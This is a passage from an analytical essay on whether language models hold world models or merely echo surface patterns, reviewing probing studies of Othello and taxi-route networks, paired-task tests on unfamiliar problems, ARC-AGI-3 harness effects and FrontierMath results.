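The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if its internal states had followed Newton's law. Instead, the formula that best described its answers made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different formula. This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the underlying law, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them. The test can't rule out that the network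 had some useful representation, because the further training might not have used it.

### Many local rules

One explanation for such results is that a network learns many local rules, each of which works in some situations, instead of one general procedure. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and Millière and Buckner report that later work on Othello-GPT supports this explanation. An invented example of such a rule is "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the disc on B4 has probably changed colour". This rule is sometimes wrong, because C4 may hold another of the opponent's discs with an empty square beyond it. But a network can combine many rules. If five rules are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 99.1% of the time. Real rules would share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

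Nanda and colleagues had already found hints of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where researchers could correctly read off the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves as expected in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network apparently uses both the shortcuts and its representation of the board.

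Local rules would explain why a small detour can ruin a taxi ride, since rules that work on the shortest routes may not work on streets those routes never use. But the local-rules reading supports the parrot charge less than it may seem to. The rule about B4 is crude, but it is about the colour of a disc, which is not given in the list of moves. A collection of such rules can still track a board, though untidily and unreliably.

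### A good map that the network misreads

The random-walk taxi network could produce a bad route because its internal map is wrong or because it has lost track of the taxi's position on an accurate map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's activity to find out which. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from that activity with at least 90% accuracy.

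They also tested whether the network uses these states. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. When the taxi was at one of them, they replaced the vector for that intersection with the vector for the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time with random vectors. The network's activity also contained information about the streets. A probe given an intersection and a legal move could identify the next intersection 89% of the time, even for intersections left out of the probe's training.

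The mistakes came from the way the network stores the map. It packs about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activity, so their vectors overlap. The angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1°, which has a cosine of about 0.67. If the signal for the taxi's true position has a strength of 1, the signal for its nearest neighbour is about 0.67. A disturbance that adds 0.4 to the neighbour's signal alone would make it the stronger of the two, and the network would choose a move for the wrong place.

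This happens mainly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which hardly ever occurred in training. Training rides began 9 moves from their destination, while those in the map-drawing test typically began 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating the same situation the same way rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

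Intersections with the same legal turns also have similar vectors, so confusing two of them often causes no error. The 2025 study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues treated such grouping as a sign that a network tracks only which moves are allowed. Beckmann and colleagues show that a network can group intersections this way and still have a detailed map.

Their reply holds for the random-walk network but not for the other two. In the networks trained on shortest and varied shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively. Even with its good map, the random-walk network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the long rides, and strengthening the signal didn't remove every error.

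The design of the network matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 layers instead of the 12 in the smaller original network, and reported large gains from the extra depth and almost none from wider vectors. It also left out test rides that required planning over longer distances than in training. How coherent a network's map appears therefore depends on its training data, its depth and the difficulty of the test, so one result can't settle the question for language models in general.

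### Whether the board in the network is about a board

Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of some domain and affects the system's behaviour. They consider Othello-GPT a clear example under this definition. Some researchers require more, such as a single coherent account of the domain or the ability to play out possible futures before acting. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out sequences of moves before choosing one.

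One structure can match many things, so a match in structure doesn't by itself make the network's states about the board. Theories based on selection add a standard by which a state can be wrong, and Millière and Buckner propose a test that uses one. When the model makes a mistake, researchers can check whether the state has the wrong value, correct the value and see whether the mistake disappears. The taxi network comes close to passing this test. Many of its illegal moves occurred when the vector for a wrong intersection had become the strongest, and removing that vector made illegal moves less likely.

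Bender and Koller can accept all these measurements and reply that the network has learned the structure of a set of strings. Piantadosi and Hill can count the same structure as part of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that training selected the states that track the board because tracking it improved the predictions.

Suppose someone trained the network on the log of a panel of 64 lamps that switched between two colours by the rules of Othello. The log could be identical to the lists of games, in which case the network would end up with the same weights. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, its states would mean the same thing in both cases. On the selection view, they would be about lamps in one case and discs in the other. Bender and Koller would say they were about neither. Even in the Othello case the discs are assumed, since a computer generated the 20 million random games and nobody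 placed a piece on a board.

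## Whether performance holds on unfamiliar problems

The taxi network trained on shortest routes gave good directions until researchers forced it off its usual streets. Critics and defenders of language models would both expect any system that relies on surface patterns to behave similarly, doing well when the patterns common in its training lead to the right answer and failing when they don't. Bender and Koller's bear example and the question about scented postage stamps are both tests of this kind.

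A low score on an unfamiliar problem may only mean that the problem is hard. The best tests therefore compare two versions of a task that require the same steps, where one version looks like ordinary text and the other doesn't.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "milk" becomes "zvyx". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so a likely sentence should be no easier to decode than an unlikely one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would decode likely sentences more accurately, because pretraining rewards them for producing probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

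| Task | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | likely sentence: 51% | unlikely word sequence: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | likely sentence: 97% | unlikely word sequence: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | most common rules: 42% | rare rules: 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | likely sentence: 21% | unlikely sentence: 11% |

GPT-4's mistakes fit the prediction too. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted by 13, which is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

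These results are awkward for both sides. A system that could only write likely sentences would have scored close to zero on the unlikely ones, but GPT-4 reversed 53% of them correctly. A rough calculation separates the two influences. Suppose the model carries out the procedure correctly with probability $d$, and that when it slips, its sense of what is likely rescues a likely sentence with probability $g$:

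$$p_{\text{likely}} = d + (1-d)\,g$$

For word reversal, $d = 0.53$ and $p_{\text{likely}} = 0.97$, so $g \approx 0.94$. For the cipher, $d = 0.13$ and $g \approx 0.44$. On this reading, most of GPT-4's success with the cipher came from guessing well. The calculation leaves out the opposite effect, in which the model works out an unlikely answer but its bias towards likely text leads it to give a wrong one.

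McCoy and colleagues start from the training objective, but they avoid the redescription fallacy by deriving a prediction from it and testing that prediction. They analyse only next-token prediction and leave the effects of later training for future work.

### Irrelevant sentences and longer puzzles

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed school mathematics problems in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve them. One version added sentences that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and scores fell. An invented example is "A shop sold 12 cartons of milk on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. Five of Tuesday's cartons were slightly dented. How many did it sell?" The answer is 27. A model may subtract the five and answer 22 if it has learned that solving a school problem usually requires every number given.

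This is a good but imperfect test for reliance on surface patterns. People also assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason, so some of the added sentences might mislead a careful reader. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones solve far harder mathematics, but a high score on well-posed problems doesn't show that a model will ignore a distraction.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In one, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper compared reasoning models with counterparts that answer without long written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large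 puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the paper took as evidence of a fundamental limitation that written reasoning only postpones.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would be about five times as long as the longest attempt DeepSeek allowed when training R1-Zero. The comment also says that some of the puzzles were impossible. The puzzle about jealous couples crossing a river has no solution for six couples if the boat holds three people, so a model's failure to solve it is not evidence about its reasoning.

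The objection about length is weaker for the other puzzles. Swapping two groups of $n$ checkers takes $n^2 + 2n$ moves, so ten on each side need only 120, yet *The Illusion of Thinking* reports a collapse there as well. The comment replies that a solution's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. That is true, but it means that something other than having to write out a long answer made the models fail.

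Small errors could also cause a collapse without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes 120 moves without a mistake 89% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time and 32,767 moves practically never. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would let it handle only about three more disks, because each disk doubles the number of moves. This explanation fits the finding that reasoning models delay the collapse. If it is right, the collapse is a failure of reliability more than of understanding.

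Testers can ask a model for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so that it doesn't have to list every move. But many textbooks contain such programs, so the model could have memorised one. A puzzle whose rules appear in no textbook would be a fairer test.

### Instructions for invented languages

In the 2026 preprint *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tried to write such rules. They describe made-up languages to a model in plain English and give no examples of correct output, except that one translation prompt includes a sentence in the source language. Following the instructions means writing text that would be very improbable in ordinary writing. If a model does so, they argue, the meaning of the instructions must have outweighed the familiar patterns.

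They report three families of rules. In the first, the prompt lists letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QX and VJ. One version describes these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. Another gives the same list but asks for a story in English. If models only repeated what they had just read, the pairs would appear about equally often in both stories.

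In the second family, the model has to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw". A second version stresses that the added verb should be unrelated to the clause's original verb. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the paired verbs.

Each rule was run 50 times on each model. The table gives medians and shows the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the uncleaned output.

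| Model | Rare pairs, English story | Rare pairs, new language | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "unrelated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 3.0% | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.0% | 32.8% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 |

Qwen3's figure is only 7.6% because its written reasoning is in English. Without that reasoning, the figure is 62.9%. Llama is the only model for which echoing the prompt could explain the difference between the two stories. The results for verbs are more mixed. The first version already included an instruction to use irrelevant verbs, but the models mostly supplied verbs that were very close in meaning. They followed the instruction only when the prompt emphasized it, which suggests that familiar patterns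 still strongly influenced their answers.

The third family asks for translations, so there is an answer key. In the harder language, digits and punctuation replace words. The prompt explains that 0 is a space, 8 is "cat", 3 is a pronoun and 7 is "father", that adding 5 makes a person female but puts a verb in the past tense, and so on for about 17 rules. The model then has to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The correct answer is

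$$\texttt{354075608095!-3408607095\#-}$$

Here 354 is "her", 756 is "mother's" and 95 is "was", and the exclamation mark attached to the verb indicates happiness. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally got the whole string right. Its median similarity to the correct string was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o had the next highest median, 0.06, and OLMo and Llama both had medians of 0.

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers searched eight large text collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. Only one had any matches, and these came from unrelated contexts.

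#### What the preprint establishes

Zimmerman and colleagues define the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the view that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns can explain everything a model does. Qwen3's correct translations are good evidence against that view. But the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot was about the lack of any reference to meaning, and someone could translate "cat" as 8 without knowing what a cat is, as the person in Searle's room could with a rule book. Zimmerman and colleagues say they haven't shown human-like understanding, or even reasoning.

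The paper also claims that its result holds for base models, but the evidence is weak. Llama was the only base model in the study. Its two stories with the listed letter pairs weren't reliably different, and on the digit language it did no better than random strings. It did beat random strings on the easier translation, but some of its outputs repeated the sentence it was supposed to translate. That sentence shares the name "Mary" and several word stems with the answer, so copying it would beat a random string without any translation.

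The preprint also covers only some of the project's 14 rules and leaves the rest for a second part. One prompt contained a copying error, and the text calls one of the models GPT-4o while a table lists GPT-4. None of the models is newer than April 2025, so the results are poor evidence of what current systems can't do. But all the models did worse when the answer used familiar symbols in unfamiliar ways, which suggests that the effect McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 had not disappeared two years later. Qwen3 sometimes wrote "sqw" instead of "qw", perhaps because many English words begin with "sq".

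### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to act to find out what the moves do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them.

*ARC-AGI-3*, a paper the ARC Prize Foundation revised in April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when the benchmark was released in March, at 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model the state of the game, returns the model's moves and determines what the model keeps from earlier turns. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses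 long histories. The table shows how much the choice of harness affects the score at four settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. Comparisons between models run on different harnesses can therefore be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

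The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because letting it keep its earlier reasoning doesn't tell it the rules. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would also play badly, and that wouldn't show that they relied on surface patterns.

The number of actions is better evidence than the score, since a player could win some games by blind trial and error. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, coordinates and plans in a shorthand it had made up for the game. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program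 to solve a maze, added rules for guards and patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail as soon as a problem doesn't fit a familiar pattern. But the games are more familiar than they might seem. Although Astra was scored on games separate from the public ones, developers have known the format since March and could have trained models on similar games. ARC Prize also notes that every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached general human-level ability.

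### Mathematics with no answer to recall

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected 43-problem version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) says the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so scores on the old and new versions aren't strictly comparable.

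If a problem has a known answer, a model that solves it may have already seen that answer or something close to it. This is much less likely with open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

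The new benchmark also addresses a weakness in earlier reports. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't say how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much people helped. In the benchmark, every model works alone on the same problems, with one attempt at each and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

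Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's solutions were a counterexample, which cost $218, and a proof, which cost $247. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, it solved three more problems. It solved one of the first two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those results weren't luck. But it made 172 attempts at other problems without solving any of them, and the total cost was over $220,000.

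The 3% probably understates what Astra can do, because the model must both find a proof and write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a result missing from the Lean library.

By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a release by OpenAI that month. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A Lean proof of the right statement removes that concern, but it doesn't show how many problems the company tried or how much it spent. Comparing the 17 with Astra's 2 therefore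 doesn't show how fast models are improving.

None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, since the latest published cutoff for their training data was in June. They could still have learned the methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains a new idea. Someone could therefore accept all these proofs and still say that models only recombine known ideas, but that description would also fit much of published mathematics.

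### Which failures count as evidence

Together, the results from 2026 refute the claim that a model's skills vanish on unfamiliar problems. A system that reused stored text, or relied only on which words tend to occur together, could not have worked out new games in fewer moves than most people or proved an open conjecture. The results also weaken Bender and Koller's expectation that a system's lack of access to meaning would eventually show.

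These scores are much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. Astra had reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and in the games it saw what each of its moves did, while the octopus had neither kind of help. Mathematics is also the subject where a model can do the most with form alone, since Lean accepts or rejects a proof without regard to what the symbols stand for. A critic can accept all these scores and still hold that words need a link to things, or that an assertion needs someone who takes responsibility for it.

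Not every failure supports the critics either. Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 and almost none of the Erdős problems, but professional mathematicians have also failed to solve the Erdős problems. The gap between the two harnesses is mostly due to memory. The failures that matter are those where two tasks need the same steps and the model does worse on the one that looks less like ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues predicted this pattern from how models are trained, and then found it. People are uneven too, but a person who can decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13, working one letter at a time, can also decode one that shifts each letter by 12.

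A model can have this kind of weakness and still score high on average. If 95% of a test consists of familiar problems, and a model solves all of those but only 20% of the rest, it scores 96% even though it gets four in five unfamiliar problems wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the paired tests on current models to find out whether they still have the weakness. They would also have to keep the models from running code, because a three-line program decodes any shift equally well.
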